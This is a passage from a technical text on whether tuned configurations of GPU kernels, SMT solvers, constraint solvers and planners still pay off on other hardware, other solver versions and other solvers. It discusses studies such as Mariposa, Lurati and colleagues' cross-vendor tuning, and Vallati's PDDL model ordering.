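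GPU code is often more sensitive to hardware than solvers are, because the programmer decides how each kernel uses the chip. A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, in groups called thread blocks. Each block needs registers (the fastest storage), slots in the scheduler, and usually some scratchpad memory that its threads share. A shortage of any of these reduces the number of blocks that can run at once.

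The losses can be abrupt. Suppose each block of a kernel needs 32 KB of scratchpad memory. A GPU core with 64 KB can run two blocks at once, but a core with 48 KB can run only one. A quarter less memory therefore halves the number of threads running at once and leaves 16 KB unused.

In *Zorua*, Vijaykumar, Hsieh and colleagues (2018) call such drops performance cliffs. They ran 20 programs on three generations of Nvidia GPUs, and code tuned for the newer two lost up to 69% of its performance on the oldest. They propose changing the GPU so that it shares out these resources while a program runs and moves any excess to main memory. In their tests on eight programs, this cut the largest loss from moving between GPUs by 55% on average. Because it requires new hardware, it doesn't help anyone moving code between existing GPUs.

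Losses also occur between fairly similar cards. The four Nvidia GPUs in *Towards a Benchmarking Suite for Kernel Tuners* come from two successive generations, with the RTX 3060 and 3090 in the newer one. The table gives the portability fractions for some of the poorest transfers.

| Kernel | Tuned on | Run on | Portability fraction |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Finding points inside a polygon | RTX 3090 | RTX Titan | 58.5% |
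| Finding points inside a polygon | RTX 3090 | RTX 2080 Ti | 67.1% |
| Image filtering | RTX 3060 | RTX 2080 Ti | 73.3% |
| Image filtering | RTX 3060 | RTX Titan | 75.0% |

The polygon kernel's tuned settings transferred between the two newer cards with almost no loss of performance. Part of the apparent loss behind the 58.5% figure arises because one configuration performed much better than the rest on the RTX Titan.

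The same settings tended to matter on all four cards, although their best values differed. The study trained a statistical model to predict a kernel's speed from its settings, then measured how much worse the predictions became when it scrambled each setting in turn. For a kernel that simulates gravity, dropping the settings with little influence on any card reduced the number of combinations from 9,408 to 112. An engineer with a new GPU could tune only the settings already found to be important. This is a sensible shortcut for a similar card, but the study tested only Nvidia cards.

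Tuned configurations can lose much more performance when moved between manufacturers. Lurati and colleagues found that the best configuration for Nvidia's A4000 reached only about 36% of the best performance on one AMD card and 22% on the other, averaged over four kernels.

Configurations tuned for AMD cards transferred better to Nvidia cards than the reverse. Lurati and colleagues looked for the single configuration of each kernel that performed best across both AMD cards. On average, these configurations reached 97% of the best performance on AMD and 81% on Nvidia. The best joint configurations for the Nvidia cards reached 93% on Nvidia but only 41% on AMD. Lurati and colleagues conclude that developers need to tune again when they move code from Nvidia to AMD.

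Part of this asymmetry exists before any tuning. Based on the medians and maxima that Lurati and colleagues report, the median configuration reaches about 55% of the best performance on the Nvidia cards, averaged over the four kernels, but only about 30% on the AMD cards, so almost any configuration looks more portable when it moves to Nvidia. The A4000's best configurations reached 36% and 22% on the two AMD cards, compared with 34% and 26% for the median configuration, so they did about as well there as a typical untuned choice.

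The winning settings also suggest why the cards differ. For a kernel that simulates heat in a processor, AMD's MI250X did best with blocks of 512 or 1,024 threads that compute several time steps before writing results back to main memory. The A4000 did best with 64 to 128 threads and one time step, which uses fewer registers and less scratchpad memory. For matrix multiplication, the large cache on AMD's W6600 could hold data for reuse, while the A4000, whose cache is much smaller, kept more of that data in registers.

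Algorithms, like settings, can be specialised for particular hardware. In 2022 DeepMind's system AlphaTensor searched for new ways to multiply large matrices, scoring them partly by measured running time. It searched separately for algorithms for an Nvidia GPU and for Google's TPU, a chip designed for neural networks. The algorithms found for one chip were less effective on the other. Running time depends partly on how well the compiler can combine the steps other than multiplications on a particular chip, so counting multiplications would not have predicted this difference.

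### Tuning on several machines at once

A case from electronics shows how far a search can adapt to one piece of hardware. In the 1990s, Adrian Thompson at the University of Sussex used an evolutionary algorithm to design circuits on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip with connections that users can change. The algorithm loaded each candidate onto a real chip, scored its behaviour, and bred new candidates from the best. One task was to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone without a clock signal.

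The evolved circuit succeeded with very few components. Some of them had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson disabled them. It probably relied on physical effects that designers normally try to suppress. It also performed worse when he loaded the same design onto another part of the chip. He found that circuits evolved this way often failed on a slightly different chip or at a different temperature.

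In later work, Thompson specified the range of conditions in which a circuit had to work and scored each candidate on several chips at different temperatures. Designs that relied on a peculiarity of one chip scored badly on the others, so the search moved away from them, whereas testing only the finished circuit on other chips would have revealed the failure without preventing it.

The same choice exists for solver settings. An engineer can tune on one machine and test the winner on others, or include several machines in the score from the start:

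$$\hat{\theta} \in \arg\min_{\theta \in \Theta} \sum_{h \in H} w_h \sum_{\pi \in \Pi} c(\theta, \pi;\, h)$$

Here H is the set of machines used for tuning, and w_h is the weight of machine h. Trying 100 configurations on each of ten machines takes ten times as many runs as trying them on one. Tuning on one machine and testing only the best configuration and the default on the other nine adds 18 runs per instance to the first 100. TUNA needs more runs than this but fewer than the full search, because it tests only promising configurations on all ten machines. On TPC-C it reached the performance of the full ten-machine search about 2.5 times sooner.

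Which configuration ranks best can depend on how the scores from different machines are combined. Suppose configuration X is 4 times as fast as the default on machine A and 0.9 times as fast on machine B, while configuration Y is 2 times and 1.6 times as fast. X has the higher geometric mean, 1.90 to 1.79, even though it is slower than the default on B. Y ranks higher under a rule that compares the worst results, like TUNA's. A company that can't choose which machine a job will run on should probably prefer Y, but one that can send every job to A has no reason to give up X's larger speedup there.

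Hochgraf and Pai tuned CLBlast's matrix-multiplication kernel for five GPUs together. Even a single shared configuration was competitive with CLBlast's separate settings for each GPU on four of the five. It did poorly on the Intel HD500, which had fewer measurements than the others and therefore contributed only 15% of the score, compared with 22% for an AMD card. This lower weighting is easy to overlook when some runs crash or time out.

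They also describe an earlier experiment by Price and McIntosh-Smith, who tuned a kernel separately on each of ten devices and found that the tuned versions could lose much of their performance on other devices. A version tuned for all ten devices at once performed much more consistently across them.

Lurati and colleagues found that every configuration of their image-filtering and heat-simulation kernels lost at least 15% on one or more of the four GPUs. Hochgraf and Pai instead let the tuner choose a small set of configurations, so that a program can use a different one for each GPU and matrix size. With ten configurations shared by all five GPUs, the average slowdown relative to the best known performance was at most 1.2 times on four of them.

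Choosing a few configurations in advance also avoids recompiling. On one Nvidia card, compiling the kernel took a median of 792 milliseconds, while running it took 0.89. A program that compiled a new version for each multiplication would spend far more time compiling than it saved.

Good results on all the machines used to score configurations during tuning don't show that a configuration will work on a new machine. To test this, Hochgraf and Pai tuned on some or all of a public collection of CLBlast measurements from 71 GPUs, then measured the chosen configurations on 292 combinations of GPU and matrix size from their own experiments.

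| Configurations chosen | Tuned on 5 of the 71 GPUs | Tuned on all 71 GPUs |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | about 20% | 50% |
| 15 | about 20% | 64% |

The table gives the share of combinations on which the chosen set came within 1.25 times the best known running time. With data from only five GPUs, allowing more configurations made little difference. Data from more GPUs helped a great deal, presumably because a larger sample is more likely to include a GPU similar to the new one.

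Tuning directly on the target combinations was still better. With five configurations, the slowdown was 1.23 after tuning on the target combinations and 1.57 after tuning on the public data. With 15, it was 1.09 and 1.33 respectively. These differences reflect matrix size as well as the unfamiliar GPU, since the public data covered only one size and the test covered many. The slowdowns hold only if the program always picks the best configuration in its set, and Hochgraf and Pai leave open how it would do so on a new GPU.

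The weights can also reflect how a company uses its machines. Hochgraf and Pai maximised the number of tasks completed per hour by a mixed fleet of GPUs working through a shared list. Five configurations chosen this way completed 11% more tasks per hour than CLBlast's five device-specific configurations shared across the fleet. This score gives more weight to fast and common GPUs, so a slow, rare one may lose performance even though the fleet as a whole gains.

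If the production machines are known and available, the engineer can tune on all of them and use new instances and seeds for the final test. If the configuration will go to customers with unknown hardware, the engineer has to keep some machines out of tuning and test on those. They should differ from the tuning machines about as much as the customers' machines are likely to. Testing on a card nearly identical to those used in tuning would reveal little about performance on another manufacturer's cards.

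## Testing on other versions of the same solver

The SMT solver Z3 had 13 releases in 2026 by 11 November, according to its page in a package index, the Z3 Theorem Prover Project's *an efficient SMT solver library*. Anyone who tunes a solver and then keeps it up to date will soon be using the settings on a version they weren't tuned on. Old releases usually remain available, so an engineer can test the settings on several versions without waiting for the next one.

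### What a new release changes

Developers sometimes replace a default value with a better one in a new release. If they choose the value that tuning had found, the tuned setting no longer improves on the default, although the solver is as fast with it as before. New defaults can also change the tuned configuration itself. If tuning changed ten of 80 options and the engineer saved only those ten, the other 70 take the new release's defaults. Saving all 80 values prevents this.

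A release may also remove or rename an option. If the solver ignores the unknown option instead of reporting an error, it runs with the default value, and the test then compares the default with itself.

Saved settings can also prevent a tool from benefiting from solver improvements. Verus, a tool for proving that Rust programs are correct, sends its queries to Z3 with a list of options. In one Verus query in SMT-LIB, a public library of SMT problems, these options select arithmetic method number 2. If Z3's developers improve a different method, Verus won't benefit until someone changes that number.

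Bug fixes can change answers as well as times. In June 2026, the change log of Z3Prover, Z3's code repository, included a fix for a wrong answer about two arrays with four entries each. One array was filled with x and the other with y, and then the same two entries in both were overwritten with the same values. If x and y are different, the other two entries still differ, so the arrays can't be equal, but Z3 had reported that they could be. A configuration that was faster because it quickly returned wrong answers like this one would lose that advantage after the fix.

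Almost any change to the code can also alter the search order, much as a new random seed does. Gains that came from lucky search orders on the training instances then disappear.

### Why a gain disappears

Suppose the default configuration takes 100 seconds on the old version and the tuned one takes 50. The table shows four results an engineer might get on the new version.

| Version | Default | Tuned | Retained gain |
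|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Old version | 100 s | 50 s | |
| New version, faster in general | 80 s | 40 s | 1 |
| New version, with the tuned value as its default | 50 s | 50 s | 0 |
| New version, without a bug that the tuned setting exploited | 100 s | 100 s | 0 |
| New version, in which the option has a different effect | 100 s | 120 s | −0.26 |

Retained gain is 0 whether the developers made the tuned setting the default or fixed the bug that produced the gain. Telling these cases apart requires the raw times, because adopting the setting makes the default faster, with no loss to the user, while fixing the bug makes the tuned configuration slower.

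To confirm that the new default already provides the gain, the engineer can run the new version with the old default value. If the time rises to 100 seconds, the tuned value is still better than the old default, and the retained gain measured against the old default is 1. The engineer can use this figure to support a claim about the heuristic, but for a user deciding whether to keep the setting, the relevant figure is the 0 measured against the new default.

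If the time instead stays at 50 seconds with the old value, the developers have probably removed an obstacle that the tuned setting avoided. This would happen, for example, if cvc5's developers fixed the message-passing defect that its tuned options bypass. In that case the setting was specialised to a defective version, and the user can drop it.

If the tuned configuration is slower on the newer version, the engineer should check the old version's answers on the instances with the largest gains. Wrong answers there show that the gain was an exploit. If the answers are right, a changed option or a different search order may have caused the slowdown. Rerunning both versions with several seeds can show whether the slowdown is more than noise.

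### Four programs and 36 changes

In *Transfer Learning for Performance Modeling of Configurable Systems*, Jamshidi, Siegmund and colleagues measured how well the performance of whole sets of configurations carries over when the hardware, workload or version changes. They timed all 16,384 combinations of 14 on/off options in the SAT solver SPEAR, 4,000 configurations of the video encoder x264, 1,000 of the database system SQLite and 71,267 of SaC, a compiler for scientific programs. They then compared the times before and after 36 such changes, some of which combined more than one kind.

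The table gives three of their measures for some of the single changes. The correlation of times is 1 if a straight-line formula converts the old times exactly into the new ones. The correlation of ranks depends only on the order of the configurations. The last column gives the share of the fastest tenth of configurations that stayed in the fastest tenth after the change, and chance alone would make this about 10%.

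| Program | Change | Correlation of times | Correlation of ranks | Fastest tenth shared |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SPEAR | Another computer | 1.00 | 0.97 | 92% |
| SPEAR | Another SAT problem | 0.96 | 0.17 | 44% |
| SPEAR | Version 2.7 to 1.2 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 28% |
| x264 | Another computer | 0.97 | 0.99 | 97% |
| x264 | Another video | 0.65 | 0.63 | 53% |
| x264 | Another version | 0.05 | 0.44 | 43% |
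| SQLite | Another computer | 0.99 | 0.82 | 35% |
| SQLite | Single writes to batches | 0.96 | 0.83 | 40% |
| SQLite | Another version | 0.95 | 0.79 | 24% |

For SPEAR and x264, changing the version disturbed the fastest configurations much more than changing the computer did. Jamshidi and colleagues conclude that only hardware changes preserve the top configurations, but SQLite kept just 35% of its fastest tenth on another computer. SQLite also shows that times can have a correlation near 1 even when the fastest configurations, which are the ones a tuner cares about, have changed order. A few very slow configurations can produce such a high correlation.

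Before measuring, the researchers recorded how severe they expected each change to be. Their predictions were mostly right, but they expected the SPEAR version change to be small, and it gave one of the weakest correlations between running times in the study. This miss is a reason to test even an upgrade that looks minor.

The SPEAR result is limited because each workload was a single SAT problem, with 774 variables in the version comparison. Timing noise can't explain the low correlations, since the ranking hardly changed when the same problem ran on another computer. But with only one problem, we can't distinguish a changed heuristic from a changed path through the search. Averaging over many problems and seeds on both versions would distinguish them, and might give a higher correlation. The correlations also don't give the retained gain, because calculating it requires the default's time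 on each version.

Some of what was learned on one version did hold on the other. About 45% of SPEAR's configurations failed or timed out on version 2.7 and 50% on version 1.2, and these were largely the same configurations. For x264, 12 options clearly affected the time on one version and 10 on the other, and all 10 of the latter had the same effect on both. SPEAR's options were less consistent. Six mattered on version 2.7 and five on version 1.2, but only three had the same effect on both, and one had opposite effects.

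### Proofs that fail after an upgrade

The problems caused by changing solver versions are easy to see in program verification. In tools such as Dafny, F\* and Verus, a developer writes a program and statements of what it should do. The tool turns each statement into an SMT query, which the solver uses to check whether the statement could be false. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", the statement is proved. If it times out or returns "unknown", the developer adds hints or rewrites the code and tries again.

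If a developer adjusts an encoding until one version of one solver accepts it, a new version may reject the query even though the program is still correct. *Sundance* (Shah, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reports that six projects that depend on Verus had proofs fail when Verus switched from Z3 4.12.5 to 4.16.0. Some proofs in Verus's own tests and standard library also failed.

In *Mariposa*, Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues (2023) tested 17,043 queries from six verification projects on several solver versions. They made equivalent variants of each query by reordering its assertions, renaming its symbols or changing the seed, using 60 variants per method and a 60-second time limit. They called a query stable if at least 95% of its variants succeeded, unsolvable if fewer than 5% did, and unstable in between. Sixty variants are enough because a query with a true success rate of 95% would pass all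 60 only 4.6% of the time (0.95⁶⁰).

Upgrades often made the projects less stable. On the newest version at the time, 2.6% of the queries (about 440) were unstable, and in one project 5.0% were. Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues suggest that the lack of a stability test in the annual SMT competition may be partly responsible, since solver developers had no benchmark for detecting the problem.

Later results show that most old proofs still work in a newer version. Shah and colleagues ran Z3 5.3.0, released in October 2026, on queries from Dafny and F\* projects published between 2017 and 2022. With proof output switched off and a limit of 60 seconds, it solved 98.0% of 11,674 Dafny queries, leaving about 230 unsolved, and 97.8% of 3,195 F\* queries. The test ran 150 queries at once on one machine. The original versions did not run under the same conditions, so some of the failures may have nothing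 to do with the version. The test also left out queries with nonlinear arithmetic and some other features.

Even a low failure rate per query can break a project. Z3 5.3.0 solved 99.8% of the queries from four recent Verus projects. If each query had an independent 0.2% chance of failing after an upgrade, a project with 1,000 queries would have an 86% chance of at least one failure (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰).

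Finished projects also give the old version an unfair advantage. Shah and colleagues point out that before publishing a project, its developer would have rewritten any query that Z3 couldn't solve. Suppose two versions each accept 95% of first drafts, independently of each other. A developer using the old version writes 1,000 queries and rewrites the 50 that fail. The old version now accepts all 1,000, while the new one accepts about 950 and looks worse. Projects developed with the new version would favor it instead, so a fair comparison needs both kinds of project or a set of first drafts.

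### What makes the proofs fragile

Many of these queries contain statements about all values of a variable, such as "every entry of the list is at most m". To use such a statement, the solver has to substitute particular values for the variable. It returns "unknown" if it substitutes too few to find the proof, and runs out of time if it substitutes too many. The solver chooses these values using heuristics that developers often revise.

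*Cazamariposas* (Zhou, Shah and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that looks for the statement that makes a query unstable. The tool compares how often the solver used each statement in a variant of the query that succeeds and in one that fails. It then edits the query, for example by deleting a suspect statement or replacing it with the particular cases that the successful proof used, and tests whether the edited query is stable. On 615 unstable queries from 12 projects, the tool repaired 70%, and 87% of those repairs changed only one statement.

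In one Verus proof, a function definition imported from an unrelated package caused the instability, and hiding it made the proof stable. A repair that removes an unneeded fact has a good chance of still working after a solver upgrade, because it leaves any solver less to search. In earlier work by the same group, automatically pruning irrelevant facts reduced instability by 29% on Z3 and 41% on cvc5.

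Other causes lie in the solver. Z3 limits the depth of its chains of substitutions. A term in the original query has depth 0. A term that comes from a substitution has the depth of the term that triggered it plus the weight of the statement used. Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues (2026), in *A Deeper Look at Depth*, show how this can make a proof depend on search order. Suppose the limit is 3 and the query contains these statements:

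- f(0) > 0 and f(3) < 0
- A: f(x + 1) > f(x) for every x, with weight 1
- B: f(f(x)) > f(x + 2) > f(x) for every x, with weight 3

Using A with x = 0, 1 and 2 gives f(3) > f(2) > f(1) > f(0) > 0, which contradicts f(3) < 0. If Z3 reaches f(2) by using A twice, f(2) has depth 2, so Z3 can use A once more and finish the proof. But if it first reaches f(2) through B, f(2) has depth 3. Using A again would exceed the limit, so Z3 returns "unknown".

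Since version 5.0, Z3 has kept the lowest depth it has found for each term. Cebeci and colleagues compared this method with the earlier one on 55 difficult queries, with 100 variants of each. The change cut "unknown" answers from 489 to 29 but only slightly reduced timeouts, from 1,813 to 1,779, or about a third of the runs.

These results support what *A Conjecture Regarding SMT Instability*, an earlier paper by Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues, argued: much instability comes from engineering problems that developers can fix. If so, later upgrades should break fewer proofs. The experiment can't confirm this, because it changed only the depth calculation and did not compare successive releases.

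The new calculation also changes the effect of a tuned setting. The Verus query in SMT-LIB sets this depth limit to 100. At that limit, version 5.0 may allow substitutions that version 4.16 blocked, because 5.0 assigns some terms a lower depth. Someone who tuned the limit on 4.16 should test it again on 5.0, even though the option has the same name.

Hints can also be over-tuned to one solver version. Developers often leave in hints that are no longer necessary, so to measure how many a Verus project needs, Bai, Hawblitzel and Lattuada (2025), in *Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification*, wrote a program that deletes each hint in turn and restores it only if verification then fails. A team that trimmed its published proofs this way would keep only the hints needed for its current version, and the next version might need one of the deleted hints. Running the full and trimmed proofs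 on another version would show whether the deleted hints help protect against version changes.

### Pinning the solver

A project can pin its solver by fixing the exact version that every developer and test machine uses. The team then upgrades only when it has time to repair proofs. One upgrade can cover several releases, as when Verus moved directly from 4.12.5 to 4.16.0. Shah and colleagues also propose giving a verification tool its own small solver, so that the tool's developers decide when the solver changes.

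However, a pinned solver misses later fixes. For example, a tool still on Z3 4.16.0 lacks the new depth calculation. How dangerous it is to miss a bug fix depends on the kind of wrong answer the bug causes. In verification, a false "satisfiable", as in the array bug, makes a correct program fail, which only wastes time. A false "unsatisfiable" can let faults through, so a fix for that kind of bug justifies an immediate upgrade even if many proofs need repair.

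Pinning the solver version also makes a tuned result reproducible, but a researcher who reports a better heuristic on one version still needs to test it on others to see whether it generalizes.

### Testing backwards and forwards

Backward tests use releases older than the one used for tuning, and forward tests use newer ones. If no newer release exists, an engineer can still run a forward test by tuning on an old release and testing on later ones. For example, they could tune on Z3 4.16.0 (February 2026) and test on 5.0.0 (July), 5.1.0 (August) and 5.3.0 (October). The results show how quickly tuned settings went out of date in the past, which is the best available guide to how often the current ones will need retesting.

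On each release, the engineer runs three configurations on the same machine:

1. the release's own default
2. the default values of the tuning release, written out in full
3. the tuned configuration, also written out in full

Comparing the tuned configuration with the release's own default shows whether the user still benefits from it, and comparing it with the old default values shows whether the finding still holds. With four releases, these three configurations, 50 instances and five seeds, the test takes 4 × 3 × 50 × 5 = 3,000 runs. The engineer should compile all the releases with the same compiler and libraries if possible, and check the answers each one gives.

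A new release is not fully independent of the test instances if its developers have worked on them. Shah and colleagues gave their first set of Verus queries to the developers of Z3 and cvc5 so that both solvers could improve on them. A later release's default settings may therefore do well on those queries, so the comparison also needs other instances.

If a gain disappears between two releases, the engineer can find the responsible change by testing the revision halfway between them, then repeating this on the half that contains the change. Testing 15 revisions would be enough to search Z3's entire history, which had about 18,000 changes by June 2026. Each revision needs to be tested with several seeds, because one misleading result sends the search into the wrong half.

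For proofs, the engineer runs every query on both versions, then makes variants of those that fail on the new one. If 33 of 60 variants succeed on the old version and 31 on the new one, the proof was already unstable and failed after the upgrade by chance. If all 60 succeed on the old version and only one on the new, the upgrade caused the failure. Slow proofs that still pass are also worth testing with variants, since Evans and colleagues found more instability among queries with longer average times.

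### Retuning after an upgrade

Comparing the three configurations also shows whether retuning is worth considering. If the old tuned configuration still clearly beats the new default, the engineer can keep it for now. If it doesn't, the simplest choice is to switch to the new default, which may already include the gain from tuning.

Before starting a new search, it helps to reset each tuned option to the new default, one at a time. With ten tuned options, this adds ten runs per instance and seed. If resetting an option makes no difference, the engineer can remove it, which leaves fewer settings for the next release to break. The engineer can then run one more test to confirm that the remaining options work as well together.

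The new search can start from both the new default and the old tuned configuration. The results of Jamshidi and colleagues suggest spending most of the budget on the options that mattered before, but searching for their best values again. This would have covered every option that mattered on the other version of x264, but missed at least one of the five that mattered on the other version of SPEAR. Part of the budget should therefore go to the remaining options and any that the new release has added.

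The engineer can save time by excluding combinations that failed on the old version, because failures carried over well in SPEAR and x264. But an upgrade may have fixed the bug that caused the failures, so the engineer should retry a small sample before excluding the rest. The engineer should then compare the winning configuration with the new default and the old tuned settings on new instances and seeds, as with any other tuned configuration.

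When repairing proofs, developers can test each repair with variants on both the old and the new solver version. This takes twice as many runs, but it favours repairs that don't depend on one version's heuristics, and it lets colleagues who haven't upgraded keep verifying the same code.

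## Testing on other solvers and simulators

A tuned option often has no counterpart in another solver, but a tuned encoding can usually be reused unchanged because it is part of the problem file. MiniZinc, a language for constraint problems, compiles one model for many solvers, including Chuffed, Gecode and OR-Tools. Automated planners, which search for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal, share a language called PDDL, so any planner can read a rewritten PDDL file. By contrast, Vallati, Hutter and colleagues (2015) point out in *On the Effective Configuration of Planning Domain Models* that researchers had applied automatic option tuning to only two planners, because few planners expose many options.

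MiniZinc may still rewrite a constraint as several simpler ones for a solver that can't handle it directly, so the engineer should check what the second solver receives. Heuristics take more work because a programmer has to add them to the second solver's source code. This is manageable when the heuristic is one self-contained rule, such as a function that scores each possible next step.

### A constraint that helps one solver and slows another

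Suppose three meetings have to fit into two time slots, and no two of them can share a slot. This is impossible, but the solver has to prove it. Let x_{m,s} be 1 if meeting m takes slot s, and 0 otherwise:

$$x_{m,1} + x_{m,2} = 1 \ \text{ for each meeting } m, \qquad x_{m,s} + x_{k,s} \le 1 \ \text{ for each pair } m, k \text{ and each slot } s$$

An engineer adds a redundant constraint, meaning one that removes no solutions:

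$$x_{1,s} + x_{2,s} + x_{3,s} \le 1 \ \text{ for each slot } s$$

Without the extra constraint, an integer-programming solver first finds a fractional solution with all six variables set to ½, so it has to split the problem and solves three problems in all. With the constraint, the two slots together hold at most 2, but the three equations require a total of 3, so the solver finds the contradiction without splitting.

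A SAT solver gains nothing, because it receives "at most one of these three" as three formulas per slot, such as "not x_{1,s} or not x_{2,s}", and already has all of them. Its search takes the same steps but keeps track of twelve formulas instead of six. Many SAT solvers delete exact duplicates before they start, but if the engineer writes the constraint with helper variables, they may miss the repetition, and the extra formulas can then slow every step.

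Symmetry-breaking constraints, which remove all but one of several equivalent solutions, can also help one kind of solver and hinder another. A timetable that uses ten interchangeable slots can be relabelled in 10! = 3,628,800 ways. Allowing only one labelling keeps a systematic solver from ruling out the same dead end repeatedly. But a local-search solver, which starts from a random assignment and keeps changing it to remove conflicts, often takes longer because it has only one acceptable version of the timetable to find instead of 3.6 million.

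An engineer who claims that the meeting constraint helps integer-programming solvers should therefore test it on a second one. If that solver already derives such constraints, the gain will disappear there too.

### Planning models tuned for six planners

A PDDL domain model lists the kinds of fact that can hold, such as "this crate is on that truck", and the available actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it, and effects. Vallati and colleagues tuned only the order of the items within these lists, which doesn't change the problem. They gave each item a number between 0 and 1 and sorted the items by it, so the tuner SMAC could adjust the numbers like ordinary options. If three preconditions have the numbers 0.32, 0.001 and 0.7, the second one comes first. The simplest model had 41 such numbers and the most complex had 109.

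They tuned the models of seven domains separately for each of six planners. Each tuning run had up to five days and about 500 training problems, with a limit of 300 seconds per problem. They then tested the tuned models on about 50 new problems per domain. On Depots, a domain about moving crates, tuning reduced the PAR10 of the planner Yahsp3 from 373.4 to 1.1. On Tetris, it raised the share of problems solved by the planner Probe from 16.7% to 51.9%. For many other combinations of planner and domain, the order made little difference.

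Vallati and colleagues then ran every planner on the models tuned for the other five, so each planner was held out from the tuning of those models. The table gives PAR10 over all the test problems and the portability fraction for the worst of the five transfers.

| Planner | Own models | Models tuned for the other planners | Lowest portability fraction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Jasper | 1,293 | 1,318–1,377 | 0.94 |
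| LPG | 701 | 757–919 | 0.76 |
| Madagascar | 1,803 | 1,781–1,833 | 0.98 |
| Mercury | 1,313 | 1,320–1,349 | 0.97 |
| Probe | 579 | 588–708 | 0.82 |
| Yahsp3 | 310 | 311–391 | 0.79 |

Vallati and colleagues conclude that the differences are not substantial and that one model per domain might suit all six planners. The high fractions are weaker evidence for this than they look. Madagascar solved only about 40% of the problems, and each unsolved problem adds the same 3,000 to every total, which hides differences on the rest. Tuning had also hardly improved Madagascar on its own models, so the planner had almost no gain to lose. LPG, Probe and Yahsp3, whose results are more informative, lost up to about a quarter of their performance. The comparison doesn't include the original models, so we can't calculate how much of the gain from tuning each planner kept.

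Another of their experiments did compare tuned models with the originals. For each domain, they took the tuned model that had most improved the score of the planner it was tuned for, and ran all six planners on it. All six did significantly better than on the original models. Probe solved 81.0% of the problems instead of 58.7%, and Yahsp3 solved 90.1% instead of 87.4%.

This test is weaker because the researchers chose the models by their scores on the test problems, and in every domain one of the six planners had guided the tuning. Going by the published scores, Madagascar is the only planner not used to tune any of the seven models, so it was held out throughout. Its share of solved problems rose from 46.1% to 63.8%. But in the first comparison it had solved only 39% to 41% with any planner's set of models, and the two experiments seem to use different sets of problems. The improvement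 on other planners is credible, but its size is uncertain.

An order tuned for one planner should partly transfer to others. Many planners stop checking an action as soon as one precondition fails, so putting the precondition most likely to fail at the top of the list saves work in all of them. Other effects depend on how a planner breaks ties. When several states look equally promising, some planners explore the one they generated first and others the one they generated last, so an order that suits one planner may be wrong for another. Plans in the Depots domain mostly use the action "load" early, and Yahsp3 did best there when the model listed "load" near the top and "drop" near the bottom.

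Harmful orders affected other planners too. Vallati and colleagues used SMAC to search for the worst order in Depots and Tetris. Averaged over all the planners, models with these orders solved 2.0% fewer problems than the original models and 6.6% fewer than the best tuned models.

The order can also change which planner performs best. In Blocksworld, LPG had the best PAR10 on the original model (10.3, against 57.5 for Yahsp3). After each planner's model was tuned, Yahsp3 led, 2.9 to 5.9. Comparing two planners on a single file therefore partly measures how well each suits that file's order.

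Because training takes a lot of computation, *Improving a Planner's Performance through Online Heuristic Configuration of Domain Models* (Vallati, Chrpa and McCluskey) proposes rules for reordering a model when a planner receives it. The later *On the Importance of Domain Model Configuration for Automated Planning Engines* (Vallati, Chrpa and colleagues, 2020) covers both approaches and their effect on macros, which combine several actions into one. A fixed rule is easier to test across planners than a tuned order, since its prediction is the same for each planner. It still needs to be tested on planners that its designers didn't use to develop it.

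### Streamliners

A streamliner is an extra constraint that restricts the search to a small, promising part of the search space. Unlike a redundant or symmetry-breaking constraint, it may remove every solution. For example, a solver looking for a magic square might consider only squares with an additional regular pattern. Any square it finds is a valid answer to the original problem, but if it finds none, the original problem may still have a solution.

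Whether a streamliner removes every solution depends only on the problem instance, so the answer is the same for every correct solver. A transfer test has to measure the time the streamliner saves, which depends on the solver.

Spracklen and colleagues (2023) generate streamliners automatically by testing simple restrictions, such as allowing only odd values or requiring a sequence to increase, on many instances and combining the best. Voboril, Peruvemba Ramaswamy and Szeider (2024), in *Generating Streamlining Constraints with Large Language Models*, later tried some of the published streamliners on Chuffed, a solver that combines constraint-by-constraint reasoning with the learning methods of SAT solvers.

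Voboril and colleagues used Chuffed to choose the streamliners they tested on it, so this comparison is not a true transfer test. They started with the highest-scoring published streamliners, ran them with Chuffed on training instances and kept the best three for each problem. On the test instances, these saved 3%, 17% and 21% of the time on the three problems, but only three of the nine streamliners left every test instance solvable. The savings are disappointing, because choosing the streamliners on Chuffed should have favoured it. They can't be compared with the original gains, though, because Spracklen and colleagues averaged only over the instances that improved, and used different instances and modelling software.

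In their main experiments, Voboril and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write streamliners for seven problems. They gave the process ten minutes and 15 easy training instances per problem. Using only the solver Chuffed, they selected the three best streamliners and tested them on instances that took the original constraint model between ten minutes and two hours. On three of the problems, some runs saved at least 98% of the time.

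To check that the language models weren't just recalling published streamliners, the researchers disguised each problem as a different one, for example by turning golfers in weekly groups into zoo animals in seasonal habitats. The streamliners worked about as well for the disguised problems, but less well when the names were meaningless codes such as "id8". These results are evidence about the language models' abilities and don't show whether the streamliners would help another solver.

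One of the most successful streamliners probably wouldn't help an integer-programming solver. The task was to colour the points of a network, and the streamliner required the sizes of the colour groups to add up to the total number of points. Although this constraint is redundant, it gave the fastest model on 98% of the test instances, presumably because Chuffed had not combined the separate constraints by itself. In a standard integer-programming encoding, adding up the equations that give each point one colour already produces this constraint, so including it would rule out nothing new, even if the variables didn't have to be whole numbers.

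The test design makes smaller savings hard to interpret. Each test ran the original model and the three streamlined ones in parallel and stopped when any of them found a solution. Cutting elapsed time by 21% therefore took about 3.2 times as much processor time (4 × 0.79) as running the original model alone. Four copies of the original model with different seeds would also tend to finish sooner than one, so they are the right control. On a problem about loading containers onto a ship, all three added constraints were redundant, and the four models were fastest on 25%, 29%, 24% and 22% of the instances. Four equally good models with random running times would produce much the same split.

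Choosing instances on which the original model was slow also makes any change to the model look better than it is, as the CPLEX experiments with selected hard models showed. This bias can't plausibly explain a 98% saving, but it could inflate a small one.

A real transfer test would be simple because MiniZinc can compile the 21 published constraints for Gecode or OR-Tools. An engineer could run the model on each solver with and without the same constraints chosen on Chuffed, and compare the results.

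### Planning heuristics written by language models

When language models write heuristics, they usually do so by evolutionary search, in which they keep rewriting the best-scoring programs so far.

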